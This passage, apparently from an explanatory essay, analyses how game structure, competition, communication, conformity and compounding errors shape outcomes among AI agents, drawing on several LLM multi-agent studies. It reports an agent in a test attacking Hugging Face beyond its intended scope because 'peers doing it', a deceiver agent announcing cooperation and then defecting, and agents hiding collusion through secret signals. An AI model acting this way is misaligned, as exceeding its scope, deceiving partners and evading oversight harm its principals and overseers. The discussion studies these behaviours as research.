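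Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, an automated chief executive starts out closely aligned with its board, which meets with it regularly to correct it. The board notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board insists. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but the boards fail to agree to do so, and Critch suggests that antitrust law is part of the reason. He called this a bargaining failure and thought that extra researchers would do more good working on how such bargains could succeed than on alignment.

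The boards face their own Prisoner's Dilemma, in which keeping the meetings is cooperating and dropping them is defecting. The principals now choose how faithful their agents will be, and the structure of the game gives them an incentive to choose less fidelity. An experiment that treated fidelity as a fixed property of the agents would miss this effect.

Christiano replied that the chief executive in this account is misaligned. To him, a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically bargain well. Another commenter argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments of the danger, and that the few leading powers could then force a slowdown.

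Critch's answer describes how competition could make agents less faithful to their principals, even though every principal would like them to stay faithful. But the harm in his account depends on that decline in alignment, so it does not show that the outcome is the same however well aligned the agents are. As Christiano's objection shows, the story also never specifies the choices and payoffs that would turn efficient production into human extinction. Such a step is still possible in principle, since in the Prisoner's Dilemma Ana's agent never makes a decision against her interests and she still ends up with 1 instead of 3.

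They still disagreed mainly about how much a firm would lose by staying faithful. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He estimated that an investor who saves 95 per cent in an economy where the average is 99 per cent would see their share fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is only about a third, which strengthens his point. Critch expected unfaithful firms to gain larger advantages early in a race, in steps too small to alarm regulators but large when added up.

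### How competition can wash out differences between agents

The same arithmetic applies to any disposition that slows an agent's growth. Suppose careful and careless agents each start with half of a market, and carefulness reduces an agent's growth factor by a fraction c each period. After t periods, the careful agents' share divided by the careless agents' share is (1 − c)^t.

| Cost of carefulness per period | Careful share after 10 periods | After 100 periods | After 500 periods |
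|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 49.7% | 47.5% | 37.7% |
| 1% | 47.5% | 26.8% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 25.9% | below 0.01% | practically zero |

This can happen without any individual agent changing, because careful agents lose customers or their owners replace them with something more profitable. Whether or not a disposition is faithful to anyone, it tends to disappear if it loses money and spread if it is profitable, and the same is true of alignment errors. A deviation that starts with 1 per cent of the market and has a 1 per cent advantage per period reaches half the market after about 460 periods.

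In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) think that choosing the character of AI systems well is among the most valuable things people can do today. By character they mean a system's stable dispositions, such as how obedient, honest or cooperative it is. The main objection they consider is that two forces will erase the effects of whatever developers choose now. First, competition for profit, users, public approval and military power will narrow the range of characters that companies can offer, or lead companies to let users customise them. Second, human instructions will limit how much the remaining differences affect what the systems do. People who want to misuse a system can ignore its advice, divide a task into harmless-looking parts or retrain the model. When an AI company decides how much computing power to spend on safety research, for example, an AI adviser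 might influence the decision slightly, but market forces and the leadership's priorities would matter far more.

MacAskill and Davidson accept that these forces considerably narrow the influence of character, but they give four reasons why some influence remains.

Competition imposes only loose constraints. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market, and today's leading AI models differ in character. Only a handful of companies, or just one, may lead at the crucial time. If AI progress is very fast, the market may not have time to weed out choices that make a small or moderate difference to profits. The table shows how much depends on time, since a 1 per cent disadvantage is almost invisible after 10 periods and nearly fatal after 500. Instructions also impose only loose constraints. Someone who asks an AI system how to vote may have only a vague idea of what kind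 of help they want, and would accept many different answers.

Some changes also have large benefits and barely make a model less competitive. Constitutional crises, for example, are so rare that customers will hardly ever choose a model for how it behaves in one, yet that behaviour could matter enormously. In the formula, c is then close to zero, so selection has almost no effect. The same is true of harmful dispositions that appear only in rare situations, so this reply also implies that competition won't remove them.

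The third reply is path dependence: early choices affect which later choices are possible. People who get used to AI systems with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something unethical, while people who get used to AI systems as pure instruments may expect help with anything legal. Companies would build for whichever expectation took hold, and each generation of models would help to develop the next. Competition would still be strong, but which AI characters it rewarded would depend on what people had come to expect.

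Finally, MacAskill and Davidson argue that early work could smooth the transition to a character that powerful institutions will demand anyway. The United States government, for example, will not tolerate an AI system that would try to overthrow it. Agreeing on such limits early could prevent a chaotic struggle once the systems are capable enough to be a threat. Here they concede that those in power will largely decide the final character, and claim only that it matters how the transition happens.

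Both the objection and the four replies to it are arguments without measurements. Applying them to a real market would require knowing how much of a competitive disadvantage each disposition creates and how long selection has to act.

### Hundreds of agents under selection

Willis and colleagues simulated selection of this kind with three recent language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to write "Collective" strategies, which put the group first, and "Selfish" strategies, which put the agent itself first. The same model then turned each strategy into a program. There were 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

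The agents played three games for 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, they chose whether to contribute to a fund that doubled all contributions and shared the result equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefited if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, agents harvested a resource that recovered only if enough of them held back. The agents could not communicate, and they saw how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

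The simulated population had 512 users, each with one agent. After every generation, a user compared payoffs with another randomly chosen user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other user's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible advantage raised this probability only from 50 to 73 per cent, but the process ran for 2,000 generations. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is on a scale from the lowest to the highest total payoff possible in the game.

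| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Group size, which is part of the game structure, affected the result in at least two ways. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back 2/n of its contribution in a group of n. That is half in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64, so an agent loses more by contributing to a larger group. Small groups can also consist entirely of Collective agents by chance. If half the population is Collective, then in groups of 4, one Collective agent in eight will have three Collective partners, whereas an all-Collective group of 64 is practically impossible. Willis and colleagues think the success of small all-Collective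 groups is probably why the Collective attitude survived in two of the games.

The simulation supports the washing-out argument, but it does not show that structure determines the outcome regardless of the agents. When Willis and colleagues fixed the mix of attitudes instead of letting users imitate one another, the agents mattered a great deal. In the public goods game, groups of Selfish Gemini strategies still achieved good welfare, while groups of Selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result. In the common pool game, large groups of Collective Claude or GPT strategies did well, but groups of 64 Collective Gemini strategies reached only half the possible welfare. Much of the damage in large groups therefore came from imitation changing the mix of attitudes.

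The difference between the two attitudes is also large, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a small alignment deviation. It favours selection by assuming that users see one another's payoffs and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. The results depended on the strength of selection, although larger groups remained riskier. Willis and colleagues use the simulation to show where imitation leads, but do not claim to know how long a real population would take to reach that outcome.

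An earlier experiment with older models shows how much the form of interaction can matter. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with Ana and Ben's payoffs, repeated for 1,000 rounds. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 per round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 3.00 against each other. Many of the cooperative strategies worked roughly like tit for tat, so they retaliated against aggression. An agent in an anonymous group of 64 can't retaliate against one defector without also hurting everyone else. The two experiments also used different models and games, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of group size.

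### What one word of communication changes

Adding a communication channel changes the structure of a game without changing its payoffs. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested this in a stag hunt with four agents, each running on a different open model from 2024. An agent that hunts the stag gets 10 points if all the others hunt it too, and nothing otherwise. An agent that hunts a hare always gets 3. The cooperation rate rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when each agent could broadcast one non-binding word before choosing. With two pairs of agents from the same model families, it rose from 52.2 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o and o1-preview, also from 2024, showed the same pattern as the group of four different models.

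All-stag and all-hare are both equilibria of this game. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if an agent thinks the chance that all three others will join is above 30 per cent. If it judges each of them separately, it must be at least 67 per cent confident that each will join. A word such as "stag" can raise that confidence above the threshold, even though nothing stops the speaker from hunting a hare. The channel works by changing what the agents believe when they choose.

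The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in the communication channel. The prompt for the communication stage told the agents that their message should help them coordinate, and the later prompt asked whether the others' words signalled an intention to cooperate. Some of the jump may come from those hints.

Whether communication helped the agents depended on the game's incentives. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested it in a public goods game in which agents could pay to punish one another. When the fund multiplied contributions by 1.6, communication raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff by 31 per cent, from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, communication raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and payoffs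 by about 5 per cent. With four players, that multiplier returns a whole token to the contributor for each token contributed, so agents lose nothing by contributing.

The outcome also depends on the agents' honesty. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, repeated the stag hunt over five rounds with one agent that always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. All four agents hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds when there was no deceiver. The deceiver made catching the stag impossible, because that requires all four agents. The share of the other agents that hunted the stag fell from 98 per cent in the first round to 43 per cent in the second, and their average payoff was 1.5 points per round instead of 8.0. The deceiver also failed its own principal, since it earned 3 points per round when hunting the stag with the others would have earned it 10.

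This is a drastic deviation by one agent, so we can learn little from it about small errors. If each of the four agents instead hunted the hare by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, independently and without reacting to earlier mistakes, all four would still hunt the stag together in 96 per cent of rounds. In a group of 64 that also needed every agent to hunt the stag, that figure would be 53 per cent. When success requires every agent, the same error rate is far more damaging in a larger group.

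El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages the agents could see, this time without a deceiver. When they told agents arranged in a ring that each could see only its two neighbours' messages, full cooperation fell to 5 per cent of rounds, from 70 per cent when everyone could see every message. When they applied the same restriction without mentioning it, all the agents cooperated in every round. The silent version also left the number of players out of the prompt, which may account for part of the difference, but losing the messages evidently did not prevent cooperation. El Mir and colleagues suspect that being told about the restriction made the agents worry about players whose messages they couldn't see.

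### Is individual alignment enough?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not compose, meaning a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. He regards alignment as useful but wants political and institutional measures alongside it. One of his examples is predictive policing. Sending more police to an area produces more recorded crime there, and a system that learns from those records sends still more police. This can happen even if the records are accurate wherever the police patrol.

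For evidence about groups of AI agents, Großmann cites De Marzo and colleagues, who count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion and find that conformity can drive a population to the opposite one. He also cites Bajaj and colleagues, who substantially altered collective decisions by changing the order in which identical agents interacted. He acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies therefore show that current training does not guarantee good group behaviour, but they can't show whether the cause was the interaction itself or small deviations that the agents brought with them. The proof that perfect fidelity can be insufficient comes from game theory, where one can stipulate that the agents have perfect fidelity.

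Großmann discusses a real incident that is equally hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that this was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the attack a misalignment incident. Yet the agent's stated reasons were the impossible task and the behaviour of other agents, which are both features of its situation.

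### Changing the payoffs

If the structure of the game produces bad outcomes, one remedy is to redesign it. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of agents as human institutions govern people, with explicit norms, monitoring, rewards and sanctions. Their proposal centres on a governance graph, which formally specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The aim is to make compliance each agent's best response, so that safety depends less on training. The paper sets out the theory, and a companion paper applies it to pricing agents that might collude against consumers.

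The fine of just over 2 that makes Ana's and Ben's agents cooperate is enough only if the service detects every defection. If it detects half of them, the fine must exceed 4, and if it detects one in ten, the fine must exceed 20. Agents can therefore weaken sanctions by hiding their coordination. Pierucci and colleagues themselves warn that agents can pass secret signals inside ordinary messages or prices.

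Sanctions also work only if they affect something the agent cares about. Pierucci and colleagues rely on institutions partly because, they argue, training can leave models with hidden goals. But a designer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't easily tell which penalty will deter it. For example, if Ana's and Ben's agents are trying to beat each other, they will cooperate only if the fine is above 5, even with perfect detection.

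## When the starting point decides the outcome

A high enough fine makes Ana's and Ben's agents cooperate wherever they start, because it leaves the game with only one equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and the starting point helps determine which one the agents reach. In their argument about path dependence, MacAskill and Davidson assume a situation like this, in which people's existing expectations influence which AI characters succeed.

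### A stag hunt in a population

Suppose agents in a large population meet in random pairs, and each agent hunts either stag or hare. Hunting stag earns an agent's principal 4 if the partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. Hunting hare always earns 3. Occasionally, some agents compare what the two choices earn on average and switch to the better one.

If a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4x on average, which is more than a hare hunter's 3 only if x is above 75 per cent. Above that share, hare hunters switch to stag, which makes stag hunting more rewarding, until everyone hunts stag and the average payoff is 4. Below it, stag hunters switch to hare until everyone hunts hare and the average payoff is 3.

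A resting state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here the all-hare basin runs from 0 to 75 per cent of agents hunting stag, and the all-stag basin covers the rest. The boundary is a tipping point, where a small change moves the population to a different resting state. In a population of 100, starting with 76 agents hunting stag instead of 74 leads to all stag instead of all hare.

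Alignment deviations and changes in game structure both move the tipping point. If every agent overvalues hunting stag by 0.2, which is 5 per cent of the range of payoffs, each hunts stag when 4x + 0.2 is more than 3, so the tipping point falls to 70 per cent. If the agents have no bias but a hare is worth only 2, the tipping point is 50 per cent.

| Share hunting stag at the start | Original game | Bias of 0.2 towards stag | Hare pays 2 |
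|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All hare, average 3 | All hare, average 3 | All hare, average 2 |
| 60% | All hare, average 3 | All hare, average 3 | All stag, average 4 |
| 72% | All hare, average 3 | All stag, average 4 | All stag, average 4 |
| 80% | All stag, average 4 | All stag, average 4 | All stag, average 4 |

The bias raises the average by one point for a population that starts at 72 per cent. A population that starts at 40 per cent would need a bias of more than 1.4 to change its outcome. A bias in the other direction can lower the average by the same amount. If every agent undervalues stag hunting by 0.2, the tipping point rises to 80 per cent, and a population that starts at 78 per cent ends up hunting hare.

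Cutting the hare payoff affects more populations than the bias does, but it also leaves those that start below 50 per cent worse off. If starting shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the average final payoff is 3.25 in the original game, 3.30 with the bias and 3.00 with the lower hare payoff. The lower hare payoff moves the tipping point most but gives the lowest average, so the tipping point alone is not enough to judge which change helps most.

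### When chance erases history

In this model, a population that reaches either end never leaves. But if agents sometimes choose at random, enough simultaneous mistakes can push the population past the tipping point. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) analysed populations in which these random changes, which they call mutations, never stop. They found that mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that can prevail in the long run. An equilibrium is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mutations become extremely rare. If only one equilibrium is stochastically stable, the starting point eventually stops mattering.

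Suppose ten agents each make the better choice given the shares in the previous round, but make the other choice by mistake 1 per cent of the time. If all ten are hunting stag, three simultaneous mistakes bring the share down to 70 per cent, and everyone then prefers hare. This happens about once in 9,000 rounds. Switching back to stag takes eight simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 200 trillion rounds. Over a long enough run, the group therefore hunts hare almost all the time, even though everyone would earn more from stag. In a game like this one, mistakes favour the equilibrium with the larger basin, which need not be the one with the higher payoff.

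A small bias can decide the long-run result when the basins are equal. If the payoff for hunting hare is 2, the tipping point is half and neither state has an advantage. A bias of 0.2 towards stag lowers the tipping point to 45 per cent, so five mistakes are enough to move the group from hare to stag, but it takes six to move it back. At the same 1 per cent error rate, the group then spends over 99 per cent of a very long run hunting stag.

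Two populations with the same payoffs can also end up in different states, depending on when their agents tend to make mistakes. In the original game with ten agents, suppose stag hunters make a mistake once in 10,000 choices and hare hunters once in ten. Eight mistakes among the hare hunters are then more likely than three among the stag hunters, so the group mostly hunts stag.

The long-run outcome may also arrive too late to matter. In a group of 100, 26 members must make a mistake in the same round for the group to leave the all-stag state. At a 1 per cent error rate, that happens about once in 3 × 10²⁸ rounds, which is far longer than the age of the universe even at a million rounds a second. Over any period that a principal would care about, a group of this size stays in the state its starting point led to.

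The wait can be much shorter if the agents meet in a different pattern. Suppose the 100 agents stand in a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. An agent with one neighbour hunting hare earns 2 on average from hunting stag, so it does better by hunting hare. If two adjacent agents hunt hare by mistake, both have a reason to continue, and the agents on either side of them have a reason to switch. Hare hunting then spreads around the whole ring. Some adjacent pair makes this mistake about once in 100 rounds.

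### A small doubt about the other agent

Beliefs are also part of the starting point. If Ana's and Ben's agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, reasoning backwards seems to rule out cooperation. Both agents defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

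Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little uncertainty about the other player can undo this reasoning. Suppose Ana's agent thinks Ben's agent plays tit for tat with a small probability p and otherwise always defects. Ana's agent could defect throughout, or it could cooperate until either Ben's agent defects or the last round arrives, and defect from then on. Over T rounds, the second plan earns 2(T − 1) more against tit for tat and 1 less against constant defection, so it is better whenever p is above 1/(2T − 1). That threshold is about 5 per cent for 10 rounds and 0.5 per cent for 100.

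Ben's agent has a reason to encourage this belief even if it cares only about Ben. If it defects early, it shows that it is not playing tit for tat, and Ana's agent will stop cooperating. It does better by imitating tit for tat for most of the game and defecting near the end. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the initial doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the agents therefore cooperate in almost every round.

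Cooperation can last even if Ana's and Ben's agents are both perfectly faithful to their objectives, as long as there is some doubt about whether one of them is. If Ana and Ben could prove to each other that their agents would always make the most profitable choice, that doubt would disappear. Cooperation would then collapse, and the average would fall from nearly 3 per round to 1.

Doubt about the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is just short of being common knowledge. The number is common knowledge if each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

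*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller) tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues on people and reported that it seemed to predict their behaviour well. But the theory assumes that players reason carefully about each other. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) used simulations in which successful strategies simply spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually wiped it out, so the outcome we see depends on how long we watch, as it does in the stag hunt.

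### Slight preferences and large groups

Some groups of language models start without any history. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how such groups agree on a name. Their groups usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model from 2023 or 2024. At each step, two agents met at random and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

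Every group settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this took at most about 15 rounds, each giving the average agent a few chances to interact. Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some much more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in their first choice.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how the agents reacted to failure. With no history, an agent on Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. But an agent that had failed to match its partner with M and then with Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. A test of a single agent's first choice would have missed this asymmetry. By the third interaction, it had raised the overall share choosing M to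 56 per cent. Successful matches on M then became more common, which led more agents to keep choosing it.

Critics suggested that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such games in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the tipping points at which small minorities overturned a convention, and the fact that initially unbiased agents chose some conventions more often than others. Familiarity with the game could explain why the agents agree, but it is harder to see how it would explain why they prefer M to Q. Where deployed agents learned a behaviour also matters little for predicting what they will do.

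The number of agents determines how much such a bias matters. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history. They used these probabilities to simulate groups far larger than they could run directly, after checking that simulated and real groups behaved alike. The study covered eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. The results below are for one pair on which GPT-4o had no initial preference.

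| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can establish either word before the bias has much effect, but this luck averages out in a large group. A simpler calculation shows how much group size matters. If each agent independently prefers a word with a probability of 52 per cent, the chance that a majority prefers it is 58 per cent in a group of 25, 90 per cent in a group of 1,001 and over 99.99 per cent in a group of 10,001.

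The group size at which one word always won ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the word pair. Interaction could also reverse an individual preference. For one pair, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. For the pair "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual preferences, yet groups of 24 agents settled on "her" with two models and "his" with the other two.

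These results favour small deviations over chance as the explanation, but all the groups started with empty memories. Flint and colleagues analysed which agreements were stable in an unlimited population. For most combinations of model and words, either agreement on the favoured word was the only stable one, or agreement on the other word was stable too. When both are stable, a large group with no history ends up on the favoured word because its starting point is among those that lead there, but a group that starts out agreeing on the other word can keep it.

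Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on, which they note is different from conflict with human values. In their simulations, every agent ran on the same model and was equally likely to meet any other. In a group that mixed models, the models' different biases might partly cancel out.

### Majorities that hold a group in place

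Agents can also start from an existing majority opinion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 50 agents on pairs of opposing opinions, such as mandatory and voluntary voting. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' opinions and named the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt gave them no reason to agree. The study covered 100 pairs of opinions and nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5.

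For almost every model and pair of opinions, one formula gave a good fit to the probability that an agent would support opinion A:

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The bias h is positive if the model leans towards A, and β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1, rising steeply around zero and levelling off at both ends.

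Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent supports A about 60 per cent of the time when opinion is evenly split, but less than 6 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the group supports B. For a large group, the tipping point is about 40 per cent support for A. A group that starts at 45 per cent moves to almost unanimous support for A, while one that starts at 35 per cent moves to almost unanimous support for B, even though every agent leans slightly towards A.

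A strong enough bias removes the second resting state. De Marzo and colleagues derive the limit from the theory of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms pull each other into line while an outside field pulls them all one way. A group can stay stuck against its bias only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β)),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.14 for a β of 1.5, 0.27 for a β of 2 and 0.43 for a β of 3, so groups that conform more can get stuck against stronger preferences. Near the limit, a small change in the agents has a large effect. At a β of 2, raising h from 0.26 to 0.27 changes an agent's support for A in an evenly split group only from about 74 to 75 per cent. Yet a large group that starts almost unanimously for B stays there in the first case and eventually moves to A in the second.

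More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. When Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first if opinion was evenly split at the start. If 70 per cent started with the second, some runs went each way, and if 90 per cent did, virtually every run settled on the second. Gemma groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always settled on renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues also tested 20 randomly chosen pairs for each model, with 95 per cent of agents starting with the opinion the model was biased against. The formula correctly separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that moved back.

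This study counts the default opinion as aligned, although for a pair such as cats and dogs that opinion has nothing to do with values. The prompt also encouraged conformity, since each agent saw only other agents' opinions and didn't know its own previous opinion. Agents with memories, reasons and principals of their own might conform less. A finite group could also in theory escape by chance, as in the stag hunt, but in models of this kind the expected wait grows very quickly with group size.

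### What a minority can change

A group that has settled on a convention can still change if some of its members refuse to follow it. Flint Ashery and colleagues let groups settle on one of two letters, then introduced agents that always used the other. With Llama 3, about 2 per cent of the group, a single agent in 48, was enough to overturn the less favoured letter. With Llama 2, overturning the favoured letter took 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents. The Llama 3 tests used a larger group and a shorter memory than the others, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the favoured letter was consistently harder to overturn.

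De Marzo and colleagues ran a similar test with stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion. For a group of 50 with a β of 2 and an h of 0.1, their equations imply that about 15 stubborn supporters of B would tip the group from A to B, while about 6 stubborn supporters of A would tip it back. If the 15 leave after the group has tipped, it stays at B. In the experiment, 35 stubborn agents moved a Gemma group to the second opinion on gender, and the group kept it after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on a group of 50. In some cases where both opinions were stable, stubborn agents numbering less than 10 per cent of the group were enough to tip it.

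Stubborn agents deviate too much to be evidence about small errors, but they show that the same change can count as a change in alignment or in initial conditions, depending on which agent we consider. Training one agent differently changes that agent's fidelity and also changes the mix of strategies the other agents face at the start.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far one trained agent could shift a team. Their Red-Black game is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five, played over ten rounds with higher stakes in three of them. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Before each choice, team members take turns recommending a move and explaining why, then the majority decides. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-14B, on arguments for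 cooperation written by a larger model.

In scenarios not used for training, teams of five untrained agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a trained agent raised the figure to 62.2 per cent, and replacing all five raised it to 95.6 per cent. One trained agent can't win a vote alone, so it must have changed how others voted. A copy trained on general reasoning problems had much less effect, and five such copies cooperated in only 31 per cent of rounds, so the content of the training mattered. Using the same method to train one agent to argue for defection lowered cooperation among Llama 3.1 agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

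Hsing and colleagues conclude that persuasion drives the effect, mainly because the effect weakened when trained agents could only announce their vote. Cooperation fell from 62 to 38 per cent with one trained agent, and from 98 to 50 per cent with four. The second drop is puzzling because four agents out of five can win any vote without persuading anyone. Either the trained agents voted differently once they couldn't argue, or the figure includes an opposing team that they couldn't influence. The average combined score in that condition was zero, as it would be if one team always cooperated and the other always defected.

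Larger teams needed a smaller proportion of trained agents. In teams of 10 and 15, one trained agent was enough for cooperation in 98 to 100 per cent of rounds. But larger teams also cooperated more without any trained agents, and each figure comes from only five runs. Hsing and colleagues attribute the effect to broadcasting, since every agent on a team hears each argument and can repeat it if convinced.

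Persuasion spread much less easily when agents met in pairs. In a simulation of 100 agents that had to trade sugar and spice to survive, neutral agents completed trades in 18 per cent of their encounters with one another late in the run when there were no trained agents. The figure was 10 per cent when trained agents made up a fifth of the population, 30 per cent at two fifths, and 55 per cent at half.

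Hsing and colleagues think that early failures lock neutral agents into pessimism before they have met enough cooperative partners. Agents that completed five or fewer trades came to value cooperation less, by one point on a five-point scale, while those that completed more than 20 came to value it more. This correlation fits their explanation, but agents that came to value cooperation less for other reasons would also have traded less.

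The Red-Black teams partly kept their cooperative habits after the trained agents left. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with three trained agents, replacing those agents with untrained ones lowered cooperation from 100 to 82.5 per cent. With one trained agent, it fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent. Cooperation lasted better in stories about a pandemic or AI safety than in the abstract version of the game. Hsing and colleagues suggest that a story with a moral purpose gives the remaining agents reasons to cooperate that they can reconstruct for themselves. But the agents could still see the result of the previous round, so some may only have been continuing an inherited pattern of cooperation.

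## How alignment errors build up over steps, agents and model generations

The main argument that small alignment errors matter most has three premises: each stage of a process adds a small error, later stages inherit earlier errors, and nothing removes them. A stage might be one step of a long task, one agent in a chain, or one generation of models that helps train the next.

### Two formulas for compounding

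The simplest version of the argument treats any error as fatal. If each stage goes wrong with probability e, the chance that all n stages go right is

(1 − e)^n

When e is 1 per cent, a 100-stage process has a 37 per cent chance of staying free of error, and a 1,000-stage process has almost no chance. The formula assumes that stages fail independently, that nobody repairs errors and that one error ruins the whole process. These assumptions fit a long proof better than they fit most agent tasks. For example, Ana can probably still take her trip if her agent misreads one hotel price in a hundred.

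A second formula tracks the size of the deviation instead of the chance of having one. Let d be an agent's deviation from what its principal intends, starting at 0 and reaching 1 when nothing of the intention is left. Then

d(next) = k × d + e

Each stage multiplies the deviation it receives by k and adds an error of e, so the inherited deviation shrinks if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

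| k | Each stage adds 0.01 | Each stage adds 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settles at 0.1 | Settles at 0.05 |
| 1 | Reaches 0.5 after 50 stages | Reaches 0.5 after 100 stages |
| 1.1 | Passes 1 at stage 26 | Passes 1 at stage 32 |

Halving the error at each stage halves the final deviation when k is 0.9, but only delays the failure by six stages when k is 1.1. Two people who agree that every stage adds about 1 per cent can therefore expect opposite outcomes if they disagree about k. Even when k is below 1, weak correction may not be enough, because the deviation settles at e/(1 − k). With e at 0.01, that is 0.1 when k is 0.9 but 1 when k is 0.99.

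The value of k also determines how much the starting point matters. After 50 stages, an initial deviation shrinks to about 0.5 per cent of its original size if k is 0.9, and grows 117-fold if k is 1.1.

Both the agents and the structure of the game affect k. It falls when an agent checks its instructions against the original request, or when the rules require a person to approve every tenth stage. The compounding argument therefore doesn't show that alignment matters more than structure. The value of e comes from small alignment errors, but whether those errors stay small can depend on who can correct them.

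### Over the steps of a task

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound in this setting because the program's decisions affect which situations it meets next. For example, recordings of a good driver rarely show a car drifting off the road. If a program trained on them begins to drift, it hasn't learned to handle the situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

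Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each bad step does at most 1 unit of damage. Over T steps, the program can do up to T²ε more damage than the expert, because the chance of a first mistake is at most about Tε and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the extra damage.

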